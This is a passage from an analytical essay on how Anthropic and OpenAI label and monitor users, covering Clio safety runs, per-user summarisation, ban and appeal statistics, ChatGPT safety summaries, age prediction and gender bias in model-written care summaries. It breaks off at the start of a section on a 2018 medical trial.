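Anthropic drops some of Clio's privacy protections when it looks for misuse, because a team that enforces rules needs to identify individual users. Differential privacy would work against this, since it hides whether any particular person contributed to a result. Anthropic also runs a separate system, called hierarchical summarisation, that usually writes a report on one user at a time.

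### Clio's safety runs

Tamkin and colleagues explain that safety runs skip Clio's minimum cluster sizes and privacy auditor so that staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised employees may see these results. When a cluster looks suspicious, designated members of the Trust and Safety team review it. They may also read conversations that Anthropic has flagged for breaking its Usage Policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude.

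Clio's published research left out business customers, but when Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it includes some traffic from developers whose own software calls Claude. It still excludes certain accounts, such as those of trusted organisations whose contracts provide for zero data retention, meaning Anthropic does not store their prompts and responses after processing them.

Tamkin and colleagues describe three groups of accounts that Anthropic found this way and removed. In the first, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic as part of a spam operation. No single conversation broke the Usage Policy, so a classifier checking them one at a time would have correctly passed them all. In the second, many accounts used an identical, complicated prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. The policy forbids such content, but Anthropic doesn't generally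 remove people for a single violation. It removed these accounts because they were acting together. The third group was several accounts with heavy traffic that turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

The resale case helps explain why safety runs keep small clusters. A research run might have thrown this cluster away because it involved too few accounts.

Anthropic also uses Clio when it doesn't know what to look for. After Claude gained the ability to operate a computer desktop in October 2024, the company ran Clio on a large sample of conversations that used this ability. Before that year's US election, staff read clusters of political conversations. They reported that most of this use was benign, but some clusters led to further Clio runs, limited reading of conversations and the removal of accounts. Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, which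 the Usage Policy prohibited. For example, asking Claude for a leaflet promoting a candidate would have broken the rules, though few people would call that dangerous.

Tamkin and colleagues write that Anthropic does not "currently" take automated action, such as banning a user, based "solely" on the cluster a conversation falls into. Doing so would catch some harmless users. At the 3% error rate from Clio's tests, a cluster of 2,000 conversations would include about 60 that don't clearly belong there. The words "currently" and "solely" would still allow Anthropic to combine clusters with other signals or to change the practice later.

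Reviewers should also be careful with the names, because the published prompts for naming Clio's broader categories slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. This makes sense for a team that doesn't want to miss anything, but a mixed group of conversations could end up with a name that fits only the most harmful ones.

Clio is also the wrong tool for the rarest cases. One person who makes a single extremely dangerous request does not form a cluster.

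### Checking the classifiers with concern scores

Anthropic has also used Clio to look for mistakes in its safety classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how concerning each of 500,000 conversations from two weeks in autumn 2024 was, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the prompt's examples, a friendly chat about favourite books is a 1, a conversation involving potential self-harm is a 4, and an explicit threat of violence is a 5. The morphine conversation could plausibly get a 1 or a 4, depending on whether the model treats the question about how much is too much as caution or as a warning sign.

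For each cluster, Tamkin and colleagues compared the average concern score with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so the concern scores account for about half of the variation in flag rates between clusters (0.71 squared is about 0.5). Mismatches can point to classifier errors, since many flags and low concern suggest false positives, while high concern and few flags suggest false negatives.

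The classifiers had often wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a résumé or job application. These documents are full of personal details, which also appear when someone is trying to track or target another person. The classifiers had also wrongly flagged programming questions that touched on security or networking, and requests for help choosing a profile picture. Dungeons & Dragons conversations were flagged too, apparently because players paste in lists of weapons, attacks and damage.

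The classifiers also often missed requests to translate sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Some conversations in those clusters may have been acceptable, so these percentages don't measure recall. Claude may also have refused requests that the classifiers missed.

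The comparison assumes the concern score is correct, but the score is itself a model's judgement. The main evidence for its accuracy is its agreement with human reviewers in the 2024 tests. If the scoring model and the classifiers miss the same kind of misuse, comparing them will not reveal it. This is a real possibility because Anthropic's classifiers were also Claude models by 2025.

Averages can also hide errors. Suppose a cluster contains 1,000 conversations about chemistry, of which 50 are harmful, and the classifier flags 50 harmless ones instead. The flag rate would match the true rate, but every flag would be wrong. The 0.71 is therefore weak evidence of how often a flag on one person's conversation is right. The list of false positives is more convincing, because anyone can see without a score that a paladin's armour class is harmless.

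### A report on each user

Even the best classifier can't detect some misuse from a single conversation. For example, a request for Claude to click a button on a website can look the same whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks.

In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described how Anthropic handles this problem. The process has five steps:

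1. A model summarises each interaction, meaning one prompt and Claude's response. The original can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, including images, and the summary to a few hundred. It records what the user intended, any real-world outcome, and details such as the language.
2. A model reads up to hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user, and writes a report. The report breaks the activity down by type, discusses possible harm and cites representative interactions.
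3. The model assigns a harm tier, using guidance that gives examples for each tier. Anthropic uses the tiers to decide which reports a person should read.
4. A member of the Safeguards team reads the report. If they agree that it suggests a violation, they open the cited prompts and a random sample of prompts.
5. If the reviewer confirms the violation, Anthropic can warn the user or ban the account.

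The random sample in step 4 is a sensible precaution. The model chose the citations to support its conclusion, so a reviewer who read only those would be judging the user on one-sided evidence.

Hierarchical summarisation examines one user in depth, whereas Clio looks for patterns across many users. Only the Safeguards team uses hierarchical summarisation, and the summaries have the same access restrictions as the original text. That is the right policy, because a summary of everything someone has used Claude for could reveal more than any one of their conversations.

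Anthropic also instructs the model to report clearly harmful activity that its guidance doesn't list. This led it to flag attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which nobody had specified in advance. A classifier trained on a fixed list of harms might have missed them. But what counts as harmful then depends partly on the model's judgement, which makes mistakes harder to define and count.

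### What the accuracy ratings leave out

To test the first step, staff compared summaries with the original interactions. Some interactions came from real use of the computer-control feature and others from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to misuse a system. Staff judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether the activity was harmful, and 98% complete enough. A rating of "Mostly" was sufficient, so a summary could pass with minor faults.

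These ratings are for single interactions, but a decision about an account starts from the report in step 2. If 4% of summaries are not accurate enough, a report based on 200 summaries would include about eight of these. A mistake about an unimportant detail would probably change nothing, but a summary that described a test purchase as a real one could affect the harm tier.

Sumers and colleagues found the reports "highly reliable" in practice but acknowledge that quality is harder to measure at this level. They calculated precision and recall for the harm tiers and used the results to improve the prompt, but did not publish the figures.

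Even if they had, the figures would be hard to interpret, because reviewers read the model's report before they saw the user's prompts. If a report made a harmful account sound dull, the reviewer would not open the prompts and nobody would count the miss, so recall would look higher than it was. Precision might also look too high, since a reviewer who has just read an accusation may find support for it in ambiguous text.

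A fairer test would give reviewers the raw conversations of randomly chosen users without the reports. But most of those users would be innocent, and the system is meant to avoid reading innocent people's conversations. A company could run such a test on volunteers or staff accounts, though the sample would be less realistic.

The system uncovered little serious misuse at first. Apart from activity by known red-teamers, the worst behaviour Sumers and colleagues report was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

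### Monitoring across time and accounts in 2026

By August 2025, Anthropic was also using hierarchical summarisation to look for harmful cyber activity. Its later descriptions of monitoring place more emphasis on comparing activity over time. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each interaction and immediately discarding it is no longer enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many tasks, sessions and accounts. This is the company's reason for keeping data for 30 days, starting with its Fable 5 model.

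Sometimes the person misusing an account is not its owner. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on the company's second report on catastrophic risks, describes attackers who take over a customer's account or API key (the password-like code that software uses to reach Claude) and use it against that customer. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests.

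Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a similar case. An extortion group stole several keys and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Any summary of that activity linked to the account would have pointed to the key's owner, who was a victim. A reviewer who looks only at what an account did may not notice that someone other than its owner was using it.

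The same report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including suspected Russian espionage against more than 20 organisations. These cases are good evidence that serious misuse exists and that Anthropic sometimes stops it, but they can't show how often its monitoring is right, because Anthropic chose the most notable cases and says they aren't typical.

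A review of contractors' conversations gives a better idea of how flags and misuse can differ. For eleven months, until April 2026, the classifiers that block dangerous biological content were off for roughly 50,000 people who worked for Anthropic's human-feedback vendors. The same setting had stopped the system from recording flags. Anthropic later had a Claude model read every message that people had sent in that period. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the results were as follows:

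| Source of the transcripts flagged as high risk | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 |
| Everyone else | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

Staff read all 62 unexplained transcripts and a random 30 from red-teaming, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Many of the 1,197 flags may still have described the text correctly, since red-teamers are supposed to ask for dangerous things. But staff could not tell from the text alone who was doing their job, so they needed to know whose account it was. This supports linking labels to accounts, but it is also a reason for caution about such labels. The review also provides little evidence of how much misuse the flags missed.

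Some business customers will review flags themselves under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced in 2026 with a phased rollout. Anthropic's automated systems still analyse the traffic for signs of stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, but they send flags directly to the customer, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Anthropic notes that human reviewers remain useful for confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. An employer's security team may be better at clearing false positives because it knows what the employee was supposed to be doing, but it may also have a say in whether that employee keeps their job.

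### 11.4 million banned accounts

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. The January edition listed 1.45 million for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) listed 690,000 for the first half of 2025. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals as a share of bans |
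|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Neither of the last two columns directly measures the error rate. If the reversed bans were the only mistakes, Anthropic wrongly banned 42,000 accounts in the first half of 2026. If bans that were never appealed were wrong as often as those that were, the number would be about 1.2 million. Neither number is a firm limit, since Anthropic may have rejected some valid appeals and reversed some bans out of leniency.

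Only about 3.5% of bans led to an appeal, and the people who appeal are unlikely to be typical of banned users. Someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. A wrongly banned user might appeal, but might also give up and switch to another chatbot.

The total also combines bans made for very different reasons. Anthropic can close an account for breaking the Usage Policy, for breaking its consumer or commercial terms, or for using Claude from a country it doesn't serve. It can enforce the location rule without labeling any conversations. The published figures aren't broken down by reason, or by whether a ban began with a classifier, a Clio cluster or a report on one user.

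The 2026 total works out at about 63,000 bans a day. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, Anthropic would need more than 650 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. Automated checks therefore probably produced most of these bans, with the careful human review described by Sumers and colleagues accounting for only a small share. This is an inference from the numbers, and Anthropic has not stated it.

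Anthropic could break down its bans by how it detected the misuse, which would show how many result from reading people's conversations. It already does this for its reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material, where 12,614 reports came from matching uploads to known images and 2,018 came from a classifier that detects new ones.

The rise in successful appeals is also hard to interpret. Anthropic may have made more mistakes in 2026, its staff may have become better at correcting them, or a larger share of bans may have been of a kind that users can easily disprove. The broader wording of the grounds for bans can't explain the jump. The 2025 edition mentioned only the Usage Policy, but the January 2026 edition, which came before the jump, already listed the terms of service and the location rules.

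To measure the error rate, Anthropic could pick 1,000 bans at random from each category and have staff re-examine them without seeing the original label. If about 10% turned out to be wrong, the estimate would be accurate to within roughly two percentage points. This would measure precision, the share of bans that were correct, but not recall, the share of violating accounts that were banned.

A wrongful ban also harms a user much more than a wrongly blocked request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company knowingly accepted many false positives when it released that model. Harmless biology questions triggered its classifiers, which blocked the request and sent it to a less capable model. This is annoying for biologists, but they can carry on working, whereas someone who wrongly loses an account may lose access to months of work.

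### What Anthropic tells users

Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* first describes research, in which it says employees have no access to raw conversations and Clio never analyses a specific person's behaviour. The last paragraph adds that Anthropic uses a different version of Clio for safety, that staff can link its results to individual accounts, and that only a few people are allowed to see them. This is consistent with the Clio paper, but a reader who stopped before the last paragraph would misunderstand what the safety team can do.

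The help page does not mention reports on individual users. Anthropic discloses these reports in the post by Sumers and colleagues, which appeared on a blog for alignment researchers, and more briefly in its public overview of safeguards. The overview of Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers and action against accounts, but not the summaries. A determined user can piece together how the system works, but neither the help page nor the blog post describes a way for users to see reports about themselves.

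Tamkin and colleagues promised to be "radically transparent" about Clio and came fairly close by publishing its prompts and test results. Anthropic has been less open about hierarchical summarisation, although that system's reports can have much more serious consequences for a user. Anthropic withholds the exact summarisation prompt to protect the system from attack, which is reasonable. It is harder to see why it also withholds the precision and recall of the harm tiers.

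## OpenAI's safety summaries and age prediction

OpenAI also has a model write notes about individual users, which it introduced as "safety summaries" in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026). Anthropic's reports on users go to a safety team, but the only purpose OpenAI has announced for its summaries is to make ChatGPT answer more carefully in later chats. OpenAI also predicts whether each user is under 18, and this label changes how ChatGPT behaves, probably for many more people than the summaries do.

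### What a safety summary does

Suppose a user tells ChatGPT that they no longer want to be alive. A week later, they open a new chat and ask how much of their father's morphine would be too much. On its own, the question looks like it comes from a carer trying to avoid an overdose. If ChatGPT has a note about the first chat, it can leave out the dose, ask how the user is doing and suggest someone to call.

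A model trained for safety reasoning writes these notes, which OpenAI describes as short and factual. They cover signs of suicide risk, self-harm or intent to harm others. OpenAI may later try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when the model should write a note, how much earlier conversation may be relevant, and how long ChatGPT should take it into account. OpenAI has not published the resulting rules.

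The notes are separate from ChatGPT's ordinary memory:

| | Ordinary memory | Safety summary |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To personalise answers | To recognise a serious risk in later chats |
| How long it lasts | Until the user deletes it or ChatGPT updates it | A "limited time" of unpublished length |
| Does turning memory off stop its use? | Yes | No |
| Can the user see and correct it? | Yes, at least in part | OpenAI describes no way to do so |

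### Who can read the notes

OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* lists no separate switch to stop ChatGPT from using earlier chats for safety. Even in a temporary chat, ChatGPT may draw on earlier conversations for limited safety purposes, according to *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, which refers readers to the announcement of safety summaries. This appears to apply even if the user chose the "Unpersonalized" setting, which otherwise keeps memory out of the chat. The page does not explain whether a temporary chat can lead to a new safety summary.

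When ordinary memory affects an answer, ChatGPT may list sources below it, such as a past chat or a saved memory. OpenAI warns that this list may not show everything that shaped the response. So a user who gets a strangely cautious answer can't tell whether it resulted from a safety summary, the wording of the question, or the model's general caution.

It is also unclear whether deleting the original chat deletes the note. Deleting a chat does not delete an ordinary saved memory that came from it, but the user can delete that memory separately. Consumer users can request an export of their data, though OpenAI does not mention safety summaries as part of the export. People in the EU have a legal right to ask for the personal data a company holds on them, which would presumably include such a note.

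OpenAI has not stated whether staff can read the notes. The notes must be linked to accounts, since ChatGPT has to match them to the same user's later chats. When reviewers assess a flagged account, they consider relevant patterns of behaviour over time, and a note about a user's earlier crisis would help with that. But this is an inference, and OpenAI does not describe a safety summary triggering a flag or a ban.

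Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes OpenAI's test of a more private design for businesses. The system, "Private Safety Processing", looks for misuse across related interactions and would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. OpenAI has not announced the same protection for consumer ChatGPT, where people are more likely to discuss suicide.

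### Safer answers, but from what starting point?

OpenAI tested the changes on simulated high-risk conversations and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response. It reported these improvements:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

The more likely cause of the result in the first row is OpenAI's training of ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up within a conversation. Safety summaries probably didn't cause it, because they carry information from one chat to another. The result in the second row combines the effects of the notes and of training the model to use them. OpenAI could separate these effects by testing the same model on the same cases with and without notes. It made that comparison for everyday chats but did not publish one for the dangerous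 cases.

The announcement also leaves out the starting rates, and without them a 50% improvement could mean very different things. If it is a relative gain, the results might look like this:

| Safe responses before | Safe responses after | Still not safe |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 70% |
| 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 60% | 90% | 10% |

ChatGPT's starting pass rate can't have been above about 67%, because a 50% gain would then take it past 100%. If OpenAI meant percentage points, it can't have been above 50%. Either way, ChatGPT previously failed at least a third of these tests, which is more informative than the improvement alone. The failure rate is less worrying because OpenAI chose difficult cases.

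OpenAI does publish absolute scores for other tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant's score on challenging self-harm prompts rose from 0.844 initially to 0.875 after a May update and 0.937 after a June update (higher is better). These scores come from a different benchmark, so they can't fill in the missing starting rates, but they show that OpenAI could report the results as absolute scores.

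A model that treated every user as suicidal would do very well on the high-risk tests, so OpenAI also checked everyday chats. Users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without safety summaries in those chats. This is reassuring for most people, but most everyday chats have nothing to do with suicide or violence, so a summary would rarely matter in them. The people most likely to get worse answers are those who have a safety summary but are not in danger, such as a crime writer, a nurse or the morphine user on a different evening. OpenAI reports no separate result for them.

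### What an average of 4.34 can hide

OpenAI also evaluated the notes themselves more than 4,000 times. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality, which OpenAI takes as a sign that they were generally accurate.

That may be true, but an average does not reveal how many notes were badly wrong. Assume the scale runs from 1 to 5, and let p be the share of notes that got the lowest score. The share is largest if all the other notes got a 5:

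5 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 4.34

p = 0.66 / 4 = 0.165

So up to about 16% of the notes, or roughly one in six, could have had the lowest possible factuality score. Very different sets of scores produce the same average:

| Scored 5 | Scored 4 | Scored 3 | Scored 2 | Scored 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 66% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.34 |
| 60% | 24% | 8% | 6% | 2% | 4.34 |
| 83.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.5% | 4.34 |

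The last row is a worst case, and something close to the second row seems more plausible. In the first row, no note has more than a small fault. The same calculation for relevance gives a maximum below 2%, so the notes were almost always on topic. Factuality therefore matters more, because a false note about suicide could affect the next answer about medicines, whereas an irrelevant false note would probably change nothing.

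The share of notes at each score would show how many were badly wrong, and OpenAI must already have those figures. It would also help to know whether people or a model gave the scores, whether the notes came from real conversations, and what kind of mistake earned a 1. Getting the day of a conversation wrong is a factual error, but a much less serious one than saying the user wants to die when it was a fictional character who did.

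The factuality scores cover only notes that the model wrote, so they don't measure how often it failed to write one about someone in danger. They also don't measure how many notes concern people who were never at risk. A note that the user "asked about fatal doses of morphine" could be accurate even if the user was a worried son. To show both rates, OpenAI would need to publish the precision and recall of the model's decisions to write notes.

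### Why OpenAI wants ChatGPT to remember a crisis

The case for safety summaries is strong because some people tell a chatbot things they tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her parents, her therapist or her best friend. She later died. If someone mentions suicidal thoughts in one chat and makes a practical request in another, a system that examines each chat separately can miss the connection.

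Human reviewers can't fill this gap alone. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read. A note can change ChatGPT's next answer before any employee opens the conversation. It is also less intrusive for someone who would be ashamed to have a stranger read the conversation.

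But a better answer from ChatGPT may not be enough, and the note does not alert a relative or a doctor. In April 2026 OpenAI announced plans for a separate feature that would let adults name a trusted contact to be notified when the user may need support.

The privacy objection is that OpenAI creates a new record about a person's mental health and gives that person no way to read it. OpenAI says the notes are narrow, temporary and used only in rare cases. These limits are sensible, but they don't help a user whose note is wrong. Suppose the user asking about morphine once wrote "I can't do this any more" after a bad night of caring for their father, and the model recorded a possible suicide risk. ChatGPT might then withhold the dosing information the father needs, and the user would have no obvious way to correct the mistake.

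OpenAI could reasonably refuse to let people delete these notes on demand, because someone planning to hurt another person would delete theirs first, and a suicidal person who wants to know a lethal dose might do the same. That risk doesn't rule out letting users read a note or add a correction. Clumsy wording could harm someone in distress, so OpenAI would need to test showing users the notes with the same clinicians who helped design the system.

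### How ChatGPT guesses a user's age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on its consumer plans in January 2026. A model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists these signals among the ones it uses:

- how long the account has existed
- the times of day when the user is typically active
- patterns of use over time
- the age the user has given

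OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a user talks about as a signal, so the label depends partly on what people write as well as when they write it. A teacher who spends every evening on algebra homework might resemble a student, though OpenAI does not disclose how much weight each signal has.

The prediction can override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up, and it can change later. An adult may use ChatGPT for months and then receive an email saying that the account now has teen protections. When the prediction is uncertain, OpenAI applies the under-18 version.

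Since August 2026 that version has been called ChatGPT for Teens. It reduces graphic violence, sexual, romantic or violent role-play, dangerous viral challenges and content that promotes extreme dieting. It also includes learning tools and reminders to take breaks. Its users see no ads, whereas OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* states that adults on the Free and Go plans may see them. OpenAI therefore probably loses some money when it mistakes one of those adults for a teenager, which gives it a reason to avoid that error as well as mistaking teenagers for adults.

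Users can see the age label, unlike a safety summary. Their account settings show whether ChatGPT treats the account as under 18 or as 18 and over, but they can't edit the category directly.

### How a misclassified adult can appeal

If a new age prediction moves an adult into ChatGPT for Teens, they can verify their age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes them within seven days and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops running age prediction on the account.

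Users can also do nothing and keep using ChatGPT with the teen protections. They can email OpenAI to object to the use of their data for age prediction.

In January OpenAI promised that wrongly classified users would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore full access. But its help page guarantees age verification only to adults who lost full access after an updated prediction. For everyone else, availability varies by account. A fault in the mobile apps also shows the verification option to some people who can't use it.

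Even when the appeal works, some users dislike what it requires. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults placed in teen mode saw the checks as an invasion of privacy. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* criticises OpenAI for promoting a "fast" and "simple" process without plainly calling it biometrics or facial recognition. OpenAI says it never receives the selfie or the ID. That limits what OpenAI learns, but misclassified adults still have to show their face or ID to another company.

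### How often the age label is wrong

OpenAI does not appear to have published an error rate for age prediction. The best available figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report in early 2026. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, the system misclassified minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases, and ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week. If that rate applied to all of them, about 12 million minors a week would have had the adult version. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* gives the same percentage, but both accounts rely on the Journal, so neither is independent confirmation of the other. OpenAI may also have improved the model since.

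A 12% miss rate corresponds to a recall of 88% for minors. There is no comparable figure for adults whom the system mistakes for minors, and that error matters a lot because ChatGPT has many more adult users. Suppose there are 100 million minors and 900 million adults, and every account depends on the prediction:

| Adults wrongly classed as minors | Adults in teen mode | Share of teen-mode accounts that belong to minors |
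|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 million | 91% |
| 5% | 45 million | 66% |
| 10% | 90 million | 49% |

At a 10% error rate, most people in teen mode would be adults. The real share of adults should be somewhat lower, because some teenagers give their true age and don't need a prediction.

OpenAI could measure these errors using the ages it receives from Persona for people who verify. But most of those people are presumably adults who already think the label is wrong, so their results would exaggerate the error rate. A random sample of volunteers of all ages would give a fairer estimate, if enough teenagers agreed to take part.

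The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* suggests that age prediction still misses some minors. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families. The institute's testers registered accounts as adults and used them over many days. None of the accounts moved to teen mode, even when a tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

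The result doesn't give an error rate, because test accounts may differ from real teenagers' accounts in age, hours of use and topics. A single claim to be 13 could also be a joke or a line from a story. Still, a parent would reasonably expect ChatGPT to act when a child directly states their age, at least by asking a follow-up question.

### Objections to relying on these labels

OpenAI's plan for an "Adult Mode" with erotic content would have made errors in identifying minors more serious. According to The Decoder, the company's advisory board on well-being and AI unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026. Keegan reports that some people inside OpenAI also worried that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. OpenAI later postponed the feature indefinitely.

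Child-safety specialists interviewed for Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* disagreed about how promising the teen version was, but all wanted extensive independent testing and more openness about how its protections work. According to Proton, Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, warned that the safeguards lack accountability and may be mainly a public relations response.

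The Youth AI Safety Institute's results support the request for testing. After the teen version launched, ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals testers thought it should have made. The testers also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered alerts. The institute concludes that alerts seem to depend more on accumulated history than on how serious a message is.

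If that is right, the alerts may work for a teenager who shows signs of distress for weeks but not for one who suddenly describes a plan. A system that looks at each chat separately would have the opposite weakness. However, there is no evidence that the alerts use safety summaries. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes detection by both automated systems and trained reviewers, so human review could also cause a delay.

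OpenAI disputes the test. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters, quotes a spokesperson as saying that alerts can take several hours to become active after a parent links an account. Most of the tests may therefore have ended too early. Common Sense Media conceded that some accounts had been linked too recently, but said that others had been linked long enough and still produced no timely alert. OpenAI could resolve much of this disagreement by publishing how long an alert usually takes after a serious message.

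OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* states that the company puts teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict. This choice is defensible for a 14-year-old in crisis, but OpenAI can only find that 14-year-old by running the prediction on adults too. Adults who want the prediction to stop generally have to prove their age to Persona.

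## When labels make people look worse than they are

Some labels are wrong, as when OpenAI labels an adult a teenager, but a written description can also mislead while being roughly true, because it depends on which details the model includes and how harshly it words them. In its August 2026 guidance for outside researchers, Anthropic warns that Clio's cluster descriptions sometimes "assume the worst".

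### How a small fault becomes a harsh label

Suppose a tenant asks Claude whether a landlord can keep their deposit. Claude explains the rule correctly but doesn't suggest seeing a lawyer. A researcher then runs Clio with the question "What did the assistant do wrong in this conversation?" (The case is invented, but the steps follow Anthropic's guidance.)

Claude has to name a fault, so it writes that the assistant gave legal guidance without recommending a professional. According to Anthropic, Claude will state such a criticism plainly "no matter how small". Claude also tends to name a problem when a question only asks it to describe harms.

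Clio then places this sentence near others about legal advice, including some about conversations in which Claude invented a law or got a court deadline wrong. The clustering step sorts sentences by meaning and doesn't separately record how serious each fault was.

Next, a model names the cluster. Its instructions slightly favour names that describe harm, so the tenant's question may end up under "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic gives this as an example of how ordinary legal guidance can be labelled. In two other examples, agreeing with the user is labelled "uncritical sycophancy" and a correct answer without hedging is labelled "overconfidence".

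The last step is the reader's interpretation. If the cluster contains 1,000 conversations, a reader may count 1,000 cases of bad legal advice, even if only 30 contained a real mistake. Clio's published 3% error rate would not reveal this overcount. Claude has no licence to practise law, so the tenant's conversation does fit its cluster's description.

Anthropic says the prompts favour recall over precision, which is another reason not to use the clusters to measure how common a problem is.

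Claude looks bad in these examples, but the same process can make users look bad. If the question were "What is concerning about the user's request?", the morphine conversation could end up in a cluster named "Seek lethal medication doses". In a research run, that would produce an alarming statistic that doesn't identify any individual user. If safety runs use the same naming prompt, which seems likely, the name could also influence whose accounts staff look at.

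### The same care record, with the gender swapped

Researchers need pairs of otherwise identical people to find out whether a model describes one kind of person more harshly than another. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, created such pairs from real records held by a London council.

The records were social workers' descriptions of older people's needs. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, rewrote each one, changing only the person's gender, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Rickman dropped records that made no sense after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and pairs whose sentences no longer matched. This left 617 pairs. Four models then summarised both versions at six different lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

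Llama 3's own summaries showed no significant differences between men and women. Gemma, an open model that Google released in the same year, showed the most. Two older models, BART and T5, fell in between. These are some of the contrasts:

| Model | Summary of the man | Summary of the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Has a "complex medical history" | Lives alone "in a town house" |
| Gemma | Had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | Had "subsequent health complications" |
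| BART | Says he can support himself | Says the same, but "continues to make unwise decisions" |
| T5 | Is "reluctant to accept" cream for a rash | "Refuses care" and is "verbally and physically abusive" |

The last two rows are the most shocking, but they are weak evidence of a pattern. Rickman chose BART and T5 examples that differed a lot in tone, and the models' output varies from run to run. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, a difference that could be due to chance.

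Gemma's results are unlikely to be due to chance. Gemma used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. But the overall gap was smaller than these examples suggest. Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health for men than for women, and about 8% more words about mental health.

Gemma's error was also the opposite of Clio's, because it made women's problems sound milder than they were. Councils give care according to need, so a woman who seems to be coping may get less help. Either a harsh or a gentle description can do harm, depending on what the reader uses it to decide.

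Checking each summary for false statements would have missed most of this, because Gemma's summaries of women were mostly true but left things out. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms, which covered almost 1.6 million chances for a model to invent a diagnosis, and found 18 invented diagnoses.

However, invented details do appear in practice. *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies*, from the British Association of Social Workers (BASW), reports on research with 39 social workers in 17 local authorities. One of them said an AI transcription tool had indicated suicidal ideation when the client had never mentioned it. The social worker caught the error by checking. A single anecdote can't show how often this happens, but a false note about suicide would matter in one of ChatGPT's safety summaries.

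### A harsher note and less pain relief

Rickman analysed text but did not test whether reading it would change care workers' decisions. A medical trial published in 2018 tested something close to that.

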